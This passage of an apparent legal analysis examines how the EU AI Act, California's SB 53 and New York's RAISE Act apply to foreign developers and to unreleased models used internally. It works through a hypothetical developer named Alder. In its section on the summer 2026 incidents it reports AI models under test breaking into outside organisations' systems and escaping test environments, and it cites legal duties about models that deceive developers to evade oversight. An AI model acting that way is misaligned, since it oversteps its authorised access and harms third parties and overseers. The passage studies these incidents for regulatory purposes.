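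New York will also have to deal with developers that face different duties in several states. Proposition 12 raised no conflict between state duties, and the Justices did not decide how to treat one. At present the frontier AI laws are mostly compatible. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict if one state required a developer to publish a test result and another prohibited it.

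### California's law under the same tests

SB 53 passes the discrimination test as easily as RAISE. Its duties are also similar, so the *Pike* test should have a similar result for a developer that sells in Los Angeles. The difficulty with SB 53 is that it doesn't require a link to California.

Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California, so an Iowa farmer who sold none there could ignore it. The Seoul company has never been in California, so it cannot escape SB 53 by leaving. Its situation resembles the takeovers between out-of-state parties in the Supreme Court's footnote, and this resemblance is the strongest constitutional argument against SB 53.

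California has also lost a case because its law reached sales with too little connection to the state. The statute gave artists 5% of the price when a Californian resold their work, wherever the sale took place. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck down the statute as it applied to sales outside the state. The court gave the example of a Californian with a flat in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The ruling came before *Ross*, so California could ask the court to reconsider, but a model with no Californian owner or other link to the state would have even less connection to it than the sculpture did.

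California's answer is that almost no developer is in the Seoul company's position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and most other developers of that size want customers there. A court is unlikely to strike down a whole statute because its wording might reach a few companies that the state has not pursued. It would more likely wait until California sued one of them and then forbid that use of the law. Even a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among appellate lawyers that covers both SB 53 and RAISE, presents the doctrine as a guidepost for state AI laws, not a bar to all of them.

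### California's presumption about its own laws

A judge might never reach the constitutional question, because California's courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state. The state can overcome the presumption by pointing to clear language in the statute, or to a purpose or history from which a court can reasonably infer a wider reach.

*Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) shows how the presumption works. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained customers to use Oracle's software, both in California and elsewhere. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime rules covered the full days they worked in California. But it also held that they could not use California's unfair competition law to claim unpaid overtime for work in other states, even though Oracle then had its headquarters in California and had apparently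 decided there not to pay it.

On this approach, SB 53 should apply to Alder, which sells to customers in Los Angeles, but not to the Seoul company. The harder case is a model that Alder sells only in Asia. California could argue that failing to publish a plan for that model is an omission in California, because residents there cannot read the plan. That argument is too broad, because it would make every duty to publish or file something count as local, wherever the company was. The state has a better argument based on the statute's purpose, since a disaster that begins with a model in Asia could spread to California, and the statute directs courts to interpret it liberally. But such a general instruction is probably not the clear sign of wider reach that the presumption requires.

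New York's courts apply a similar presumption. It matters less for RAISE because the legislature wrote a territorial link into the law, so a judge only has to decide what that link means.

### A court's power over a foreign developer

Even if a state's law validly covers Alder, the state needs a court with power over it, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law. Since *International Shoe* (1945), the Supreme Court has read this to require a defendant to have certain minimum contacts with the state before a court there can bind it.

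Courts where a company is incorporated or has its head office can hear almost any claim against it, and for Alder those courts are in country A. A New York court can hear a case against Alder only if Alder has deliberately directed activity at the state and the claim arises from or relates to that activity. Both conditions are met if Alder sells API access to a Manhattan law firm and breaks RAISE's rules for the same model. Closing the sales office would not change this, because regular remote sales are enough.

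In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit made it somewhat easier to sue an online company. A Californian claimed that the Canadian company Shopify had put tracking software on his phone while he was buying clothes online. Shopify replied that it ran the same service everywhere and had not singled out California. The court held that courts in California could hear the case because Shopify knew it was dealing with a customer there.

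A state's courts may lack jurisdiction over a company whose products reach the state only through indirect sales. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine injured a worker in New Jersey. Its English manufacturer had sold it through an American distributor, and at most four of the manufacturer's machines had reached the state. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the worker's case. Alder could rely on this ruling if a company in Singapore built an assistant on its model and sold the assistant to a hotel in Brooklyn. RAISE might cover the model because it operates in New York, but the state's courts could not try Alder for breaking the rules. A federal court there normally has to observe the same limits when it applies state law.

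A claim about a model never sold in the state may fail for the same reason. Suppose Alder sells one model in Los Angeles and another only in Asia, and California sues because Alder published no plan for the second. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Court allowed people to sue Ford in their home states over cars it had first sold elsewhere, because Ford had also sold the same car models in those states. Alder has never sold its second model in California, so the claim's connection to the state is weaker. SB 53's lack of a territorial link therefore causes problems at each stage, but a suit over the model sold in Los Angeles should meet none of these objections.

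### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a single national AI policy and told the attorney general to set up a group to sue states. The attorney general created the group on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations among the grounds for suing. The order also put conditions on federal funding and asked officials to draft legislation, according to a post on Notice & Comment.

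The order did not cancel any state law because, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains, federal law overrides state law only when Congress has acted or has authorised an agency to act. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1994, when it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies. Barclays Bank had cited executive branch statements against the tax, and the Court answered that statements without the force of law could not invalidate it.

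Presidents have more power to override a state law when it interferes with diplomacy. In 1999 California required insurers that did business there to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors claim on them. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it conflicted with agreements the president had negotiated with European governments, even though the insurers did business in California. An international agreement on AI safety reports could invalidate SB 53 in the same way, but a presidential order about domestic policy should not.

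The task force's first success came in Colorado and had little to do with the state's territorial reach. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. State lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. The case ended so quickly that the court seems not to have ruled on xAI's interstate commerce claim.

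As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE. The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating the department's own enforcement, not challenging states.

Most of the arguments in these disputes would apply equally to a developer that trained its model in Oakland:

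| Argument | Subject | Who has made it | Does the developer's location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state regulates people outside it | Territory | xAI, against Colorado | Yes |
| The law burdens interstate commerce | Territory and cost | xAI, against Colorado | Partly |
| The law forces a company to speak | Speech | xAI, against Colorado and California | No |
| The law exposes trade secrets | Property | xAI, against California | No |
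| The law requires or permits discrimination | Equal protection | xAI and the Justice Department, against Colorado | No |
| Federal law overrides the state's law | Federal supremacy | The executive order proposes it | No |

Florida has since raised the territorial question more directly than any of these laws. Its attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). An order against unsafe sales in Florida would be ordinary. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so an order against development would let a Florida judge decide what engineers in California may do.

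### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The most advanced case against a California AI law is about speech. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training-data documentation law, under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI did not make the dormant Commerce Clause argument it later used against Colorado.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, in March 2026. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company normally has to show at that stage that it is likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* says xAI came closest on its speech claim. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a rule that makes a company speak directly to the public rather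 than report to the government.

This distinction could matter for SB 53 and RAISE because both require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to officials. A court might strike down the publication duties but leave the reporting duties in place. The Ninth Circuit recently divided California's climate disclosure rules along a different line. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported in November 2026 that the court let the state require figures for a company's own emissions and purchased energy but paused the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

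*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. If xAI wins, developers may avoid some disclosure duties even for models they train in California. If xAI loses, a foreign developer can still argue that California has no authority over it.

### What Congress could change

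Congress could settle this by overriding the state laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) described a separate bargain the White House was negotiating at the time, in which Congress would limit state AI laws and pass child safety rules for the internet. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

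In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Frazier (2026) would rather not wait for Congress. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, he argues that a century of Supreme Court decisions already contains an unnamed principle against state laws that obstruct matters of national importance. But he has to draw this principle from the "spirit" of the Constitution, and the Justices' caution in *Ross* makes them unlikely to adopt it soon.

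Under the House draft's wording, the choice of connecting factor would matter. SB 53's duty to publish a safety plan begins when a company trains a large model, so it plainly targets development. The law also requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, and California could argue that this duty targets supply. A state might then try to save its development rules by rewriting them as conditions of sale.

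California had earlier banned the sale of meat from animals, including pigs, that could not walk, although federal law already governed how slaughterhouses handled them and barred states from adding requirements. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the sales ban was an indirect attempt to regulate slaughterhouses and that federal law overrode it. Proposition 12 survived eleven years later because Congress had passed no law about pig pens.

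## Do the laws reach models that are never released?

A developer can use a powerful model for years without selling it to anyone, so legal duties that begin when customers get the model may never apply. This problem is greatest for the EU's AI Act, which applies to models that developers place on the Union market. California and New York tie several duties to training or to a company's own use of a model, but a foreign developer that keeps its model in its own country may have little connection with either state.

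AI developers commonly use their own models inside the company, a practice called internal deployment. Matteo Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (May 2026 version) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Most of these models eventually reach customers, but a company can keep a model internal permanently if it is too expensive to run for the public or too dangerous to sell.

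Internal use can also be riskier than a public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's private code or start training runs. Customers and journalists soon notice when a public chatbot misbehaves, but a regulator usually learns only what the company chooses to disclose about an internal model.

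### How a model without customers could be on the market

A laboratory that supplies its model to nobody does not look like a provider under the AI Act. The argument that the Act can cover it anyway has five steps:

1. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places the model on the market.
2. Staff rarely use a bare model. Engineers connect it to a chat window, the company's code and other tools, and this turns it into an AI system.
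3. The Act covers systems that a developer puts into service as well as systems it sells, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use in the Union".
4. Under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. The developer therefore owes the duties for general-purpose models, although it has no customers for this one.

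Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the shorter argument that using a model in one's own business already counts as placing it on the market. The shorter argument has some support, for example in the EU's deforestation regulation, which treats a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity. But the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules requires a supply to involve at least two parties, and a company that uses its own model is only one. As Pistillo concedes, the shorter argument would also erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

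Recital 97 is the weak point of the longer argument. EU courts use recitals to explain the articles of a law, but a recital cannot add a rule that the articles lack. Pistillo relies on this limit to reject a generous reading of recital 109 that might widen the Act's research exemption. Alder's lawyers could use the same limit against him. Article 2(1)(a) mentions both market placement and putting into service for systems, but only market placement for models, and the legislators could easily have added putting into service for models too.

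Supporters of the narrower view could add that recital 97 has an obvious purpose other than covering internal use, which is to stop a company from selling a chatbot and then claiming that it never supplied the underlying model. The words "put into service" also make sense on this view, since a developer can put a system into service by handing it directly to a customer.

Pistillo replies that leaving out internal models would produce an odd result, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, more specialised models but not the most capable models. This is a fair point about the Act's purpose, but the contrast is smaller in practice. The heaviest duties for systems depend on what people use them for, such as choosing whom to hire, so few duties would apply to a specialised coding tool anyway.

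Andrš also thinks the Act may cover unreleased models, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, because that work often takes place in-house. The argument from recital 97 is strong enough that a careful company should plan for it, but the Commission could not count on winning with it in court.

### Internal processes and systemic risk

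Even if internal use can amount to market placement, recital 97 exempts some of it. The duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list internal use that fails either condition as an example of market placement.

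Suppose Alder keeps its new model in-house and sells only older ones. The exemption plainly applies if its finance team uses the new model to match invoices with payments. Managers who use it to rank applicants for a job in Paris are clearly outside the exemption, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights.

Most internal use of a frontier model will fall between these examples. Suppose Alder's engineers use the new model to write code for the older service that Alder sells in Paris. Alder ran that service before the new model existed, so the model was not essential at the start. But after the model has written most of the code for a year, the engineers may be unable to keep the service running without it. The recital does not specify when a model that began as a convenience becomes essential. The recital is even harder to apply to a model that helps design its successor, because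 the product to which the model is supposedly essential does not exist yet.

The next sentence of the recital may make these distinctions irrelevant for Alder. It provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do, and the Act presumes that Alder's model is one of them. But the exemption for internal processes begins with "in any case", so both provisions are worded as absolute.

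The more sensible reading is that the exemption covers ordinary models but not systemic-risk models, because otherwise the word "always" would add very little. But "always" can only remove an exemption. If Alder persuades a court that internal use is not market placement, there is no duty to be exempt from, and the word has no effect.

### The research exclusions

Three provisions of the Act exclude research, and companies could invoke any of them for an internal model.

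| Provision | What it excludes | Effect on Alder's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development | None, if engineers also use the model to improve products |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development on a system or model before market placement or putting into service | Protects the work until regular internal use begins |
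| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before market placement, which fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model | Depends on whether internal use counts as market placement |

Article 2(6) is narrower than it sounds. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and a developer's work on its next commercial model seems to be product-oriented. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, work counts as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process at full scale.

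Applied to AI, this suggests asking how large the work is and what it is for. Researchers sometimes train a small model to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal, in order to study that flaw. Pistillo would treat such a model as scientific, but would treat work on getting more computation out of the same chips as product research. Size is an unreliable guide, though, since the particle collider at CERN is enormous and is used for pure science. Scientific research is also a much broader category under EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work.

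Alder's engineers use their model for everyday coding, so Alder would have trouble meeting the "sole" requirement even on the broader view. A more cautious company might put the same general model inside a separate system built only for scientific work. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether it is enough for the system alone to qualify.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers research on a model but not research that uses the model as a tool. It covers Alder's experiments and testing. It may also cover the training run, although the Commission treats the developer's duties as beginning when that run starts. If "putting into service" includes internal use, the exclusion ends once Alder's engineers start using the model in their daily work.

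The exclusion in Article 3(63) is the most difficult one for Pistillo's argument because it covers models "used for" research and development. Read literally, that includes a model that helps engineers build its successor. The exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market, so the outcome depends on whether a court starts with the definition or with recital 97. If it starts with the definition, Alder's model is not a general-purpose model, and recital 97 does not apply because it concerns developers of general-purpose models. If it starts with recital 97, Alder placed the model on the market when its engineers began using it, and the exclusion has already ended.

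Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole" purpose of research, development and prototyping, so it would not cover a model that also answers staff emails. It might still cover a model that only does AI research, even though many safety researchers worry most about that internal use.

### Where must the internal use take place?

Even if the argument from recital 97 succeeds, whether the Act applies still depends on where Alder uses the model. The Act's definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", and market placement refers to the Union market. Pistillo regards the meaning of both phrases as unsettled, but neither seems to fit if only engineers in country A use the model. Alder's sales of older models in Paris do not change this, since each model has to reach the Union market separately.

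Use by staff in the EU would probably be enough to bring an unreleased model under the Act. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that lets employees in its EU offices use an internal system. If two salespeople in Alder's small Paris office draft emails with the new model, Alder is using it in the Union. If "always" does override the exemption for internal processes, those few emails would bring the model under the Act's strictest duties. A judge may find that hard to accept, although a single paying customer in Paris would have the same effect.

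The legal form of the office could matter more than the number of people in it. Unlike a branch, a French subsidiary is a separate legal person from Alder. If Alder gives a subsidiary access to the model and charges for it through the group's accounts, there are two parties, an agreement and a payment. This looks much more like ordinary supply than giving a branch access does, and the Commission might not need to rely on recital 97. The theory appears to be untested, but the office's legal form would be the first thing to check in a real case, because foreign companies often run their European offices through subsidiaries.

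Alder might also rent servers in Sweden to run the model for engineers in country A. The Act does not address whether this counts as using the model in the EU. The better view is that it doesn't, because the people who use the model and benefit from it are outside the EU, although the chips running it are in Sweden.

Two other rules in Article 2 might apply to Alder, but both concern AI systems, and neither would by itself make Alder assess the model's systemic risk or document its training. Alder might count as a deployer of an AI system because its Paris staff use one. The rule on output used in the Union might apply if staff in country A have the model write a research report and send it to Paris.

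In any case, Alder can easily avoid the trigger. It would lose all its EU customers by leaving the EU market, but it can keep an internal model out of the Union by changing one office's access settings. A developer that wanted to stay outside the Act could do this on the day it finished training the model.

### The incidents of summer 2026

These questions were mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI models under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Arnold and Llerena identify two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only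 research model, in a technical report that Andrš quotes.

At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported a similar disclosure by Anthropic, whose models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale dangers. The incidents therefore involved the kind of risk that the Act's strictest duties are meant to address, but it is much less clear whether those duties applied to the models.

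The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Hugging Face systems were real. MLex (2026) described this as a gap in the law, because it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test environment that its developer thought was closed.

The Act's definition of real-world testing favours the companies. It covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. This describes a deliberate trial, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on its own patients. A test that accidentally reaches someone else's computers does not fit it well.

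Even if Article 2(8) does not protect the companies, the Commission still has to show that the Act covers the model. The Commission would need the argument from recital 97 if OpenAI never supplied the model to anyone. An internal test is not obviously first use for a system's intended purpose, so the test alone may not put the system into service. The Commission would have a much stronger case if staff in OpenAI's European offices had also been using the model for their ordinary work.

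The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market by July, testing Sol was not testing "prior to" market placement, and OpenAI already had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks. The Commission could investigate the incident on that basis without deciding what the Act requires for the unreleased model.

The unreleased model might also fall under the Act because of how it was made. If OpenAI made the research model by further training one that it already sold in Europe, the Commission could, under its guidelines, treat the two as a single model that was already on the market. If the research model came from a new pre-training run, it would be a separate model, and the Commission would again have to rely on recital 97.

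### The Commission's position

The Commission has so far relied on the idea that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the developer of an advanced model must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the duties cover tests during development, wherever they happen and whoever has access to the model.

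Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers go further, arguing that the research exemption puts testing entirely outside the Act's reach. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs and mainly lacks staff and political support. But the strongest powers he lists, to restrict or recall a dangerous model, apply to models on the EU market.

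The lifecycle argument works well for a model that eventually goes on sale. Once Alder supplies its model in Paris, the Commission can ask what Alder did during the months when only its engineers had access. For a model that never goes on sale, the argument assumes that the Act applies, which is the point in dispute. The lifecycle determines how long the duties last once the Act applies, but it doesn't explain why the Act should apply to a model that nobody in the EU has bought or used.

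This could reward a developer for cancelling a launch after a test goes wrong. Suppose Alder plans to launch its model in Paris in March, and a test goes badly wrong in January. If Alder launches anyway, the Commission can examine the test. If Alder cancels the launch and keeps the model for its staff in country A, the Commission loses the strongest basis for its authority, even though the model is no safer and Alder is still using it.

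The AI Office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot leave.

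Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both received such requests. Constantin recounts that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

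A company can answer a request for information without accepting that the Act covers the model in question, so the requests do little to settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. A formal investigation might settle more, but only if the Commission bases its case on those models. It would be safer for the Commission to ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic adequately manage the risks of models they already sell in Europe, and to treat the incidents as evidence of how they manage risk.

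### Does a developer have to report such an incident?

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Commentators disagree about whether this duty covered the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but warn that it may not cover future incidents. Küsters thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before market placement.

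The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol could explain why one incident would be reportable and another would not. If a model on the EU market is involved in an incident, its provider already has a duty to report it. If only an unreleased model is involved, the provider can deny that it had any duties for that model. Herbosch notes that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but a company may report an incident without being legally required to, simply because it would be unwise not to.

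A developer also has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Someone can break into a company's systems without causing any of these. The Commission's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

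OpenAI has been inconsistent about which incidents it reports. It filed a report about an incident involving a German wiki, in which nothing was stolen and nobody demonstrated measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has explained which duty that report was meant to satisfy. But OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

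Arnold and Llerena conclude that information-sharing requirements need to improve. For unreleased models, the simplest improvement would be a duty triggered by the incident itself. If a developer's model enters the systems of a company in Lyon, it has an effect in France even if the developer has never sold it.

### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a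 summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from internal use.

These duties do not depend on a sale, so a developer in San Francisco cannot avoid them by keeping the model from customers. New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties, but only for models with a link to the state.

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the AI Act in January 2026, shortly before New York's governor signed the final amendment. They credit both states with expressly addressing internal use but find several weaknesses. Neither law defines "extensively". Alder surely isn't using the model extensively if twelve engineers try it for a week, and surely is if two thousand employees rely on it every day, but between those cases Alder decides when its use becomes extensive.

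The three-month interval also suits a product with occasional releases better than a model that changes constantly. If Alder retrains its internal model every week, it produces about thirteen versions between one summary and the next. The laws do not define which changes require an earlier update. Officials receive a summary of the assessment but not the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check. New York's registration system identifies the developers but does not list the models they use internally.

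Kwon and Casper find a related weakness in the EU. Under the Code of Practice, developers must provide their most detailed assessment of a model when they release it externally, but only general documents about company policy for an internal model. Even if a court accepted the argument from recital 97, the Commission could therefore still have little information about an internal model.

A US federal bill from September 2025, which Kwon and Casper also examine, could have the same problem. It defines a developer broadly, but defines deploying as giving access to people outside the company. Officials could request a developer's code and model weights, but the bill has no enforcement mechanism for a system that stays inside the company.

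The summer's incidents were probably too small to report under either state law. Developers have to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company falls far short of this. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

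California's SB 53 covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models but would not require the companies to report most incidents of this kind. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for a serious incident, but it may not cover the model that caused it.

California's advantage is much smaller against a foreign company. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many of their engineers in San Francisco, so the state can regulate what they do there without relying on its market. Alder has a sales office in Los Angeles, but that office has never used or sold the new model. SB 53's wording covers the model, but California would face the same obstacles in court as it would with a model that Alder sells only in Asia.

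### Alder keeps its model

The answers for Alder depend on who has access to the model and where they work. In every case in the table, Alder sells its older products in Paris, Los Angeles and New York.

| What Alder does with the new model | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only engineers in country A use it | Probably not covered | Covered on the wording, but hard to enforce | Not covered |
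| The Paris sales office also uses it | Arguably covered, through recital 97 or supply to a subsidiary | No change | Not covered |
| The Los Angeles sales office also uses it | Probably not covered | Covered, with a local link | Not covered |
| The New York sales office also uses it | Probably not covered | No change | Probably covered, as the model operates partly in the state |
| Alder makes it by fine-tuning a model it already sells in all three places | Covered, on the Commission's view of what counts as the same model | Covered, with a stronger local link | Covered if it counts as the same model |
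| Alder starts selling it in all three places a year later | Covered, including the risks Alder had to manage during training | Covered, with a transparency report due | Covered from the launch at the latest, with a transparency report due |

A market-based law is least able to reach the developer in the first row. Alder could use its most capable model every day to improve the products it sells in Paris, and European customers would benefit without the model ever being on their market. The Commission could argue that the model had become essential to those products, but it would still have to explain how work done entirely in country A counts as use in the Union.

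## What can regulators do to a developer based abroad?

If Alder sells a model in Paris and ignores the AI Act, the European Commission can question Alder, test the model, order it off the market and fine the company. But Commission officials cannot simply enter Alder's offices in country A. Each step depends on Alder's cooperation or on a person, property or business that Alder has in the EU.

### A representative in the Union

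A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. A copy should therefore be available in the EU even if the provider stops responding to regulators.

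Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can deal with a provider's representative instead of the provider (RGPD, *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*). But the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to providers, so the representative can't be fined in Alder's place if Alder refuses to pay. EU law on medical devices is stricter. If a foreign manufacturer neglects its duties, its representative shares its liability for defective devices.

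The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. The Commission then gets a warning but loses its local contact just as a dispute begins. Alder would then have to find a replacement or commit a further breach.

Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Alder's model is far too large to qualify for this exemption. A foreign non-profit that publishes a small model probably qualifies, so the Commission may have no one in Europe to contact about it.

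### Questions, tests and orders

The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if there may be a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

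Distance limits this power less than most. An evaluator in Brussels can send dangerous requests to Alder's servers in country A, and could learn something from an ordinary customer account even if Alder refused to help. She would learn little this way about the safeguards around the weights or about versions that Alder does not sell. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff. It could easily reach Alder's salespeople in Paris, but the engineers who trained the model are in country A.

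Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure, which are listed in RGPD's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. It can ask a provider to meet its ordinary duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, though the Commission must still consider the measure necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

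Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising to change their behaviour.

### Practice since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not sufficient.

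The AI Office took its first formal step in late August, when it sent out information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many were Chinese. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

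The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests had two purposes. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted about 20 models without the required summary in early August.

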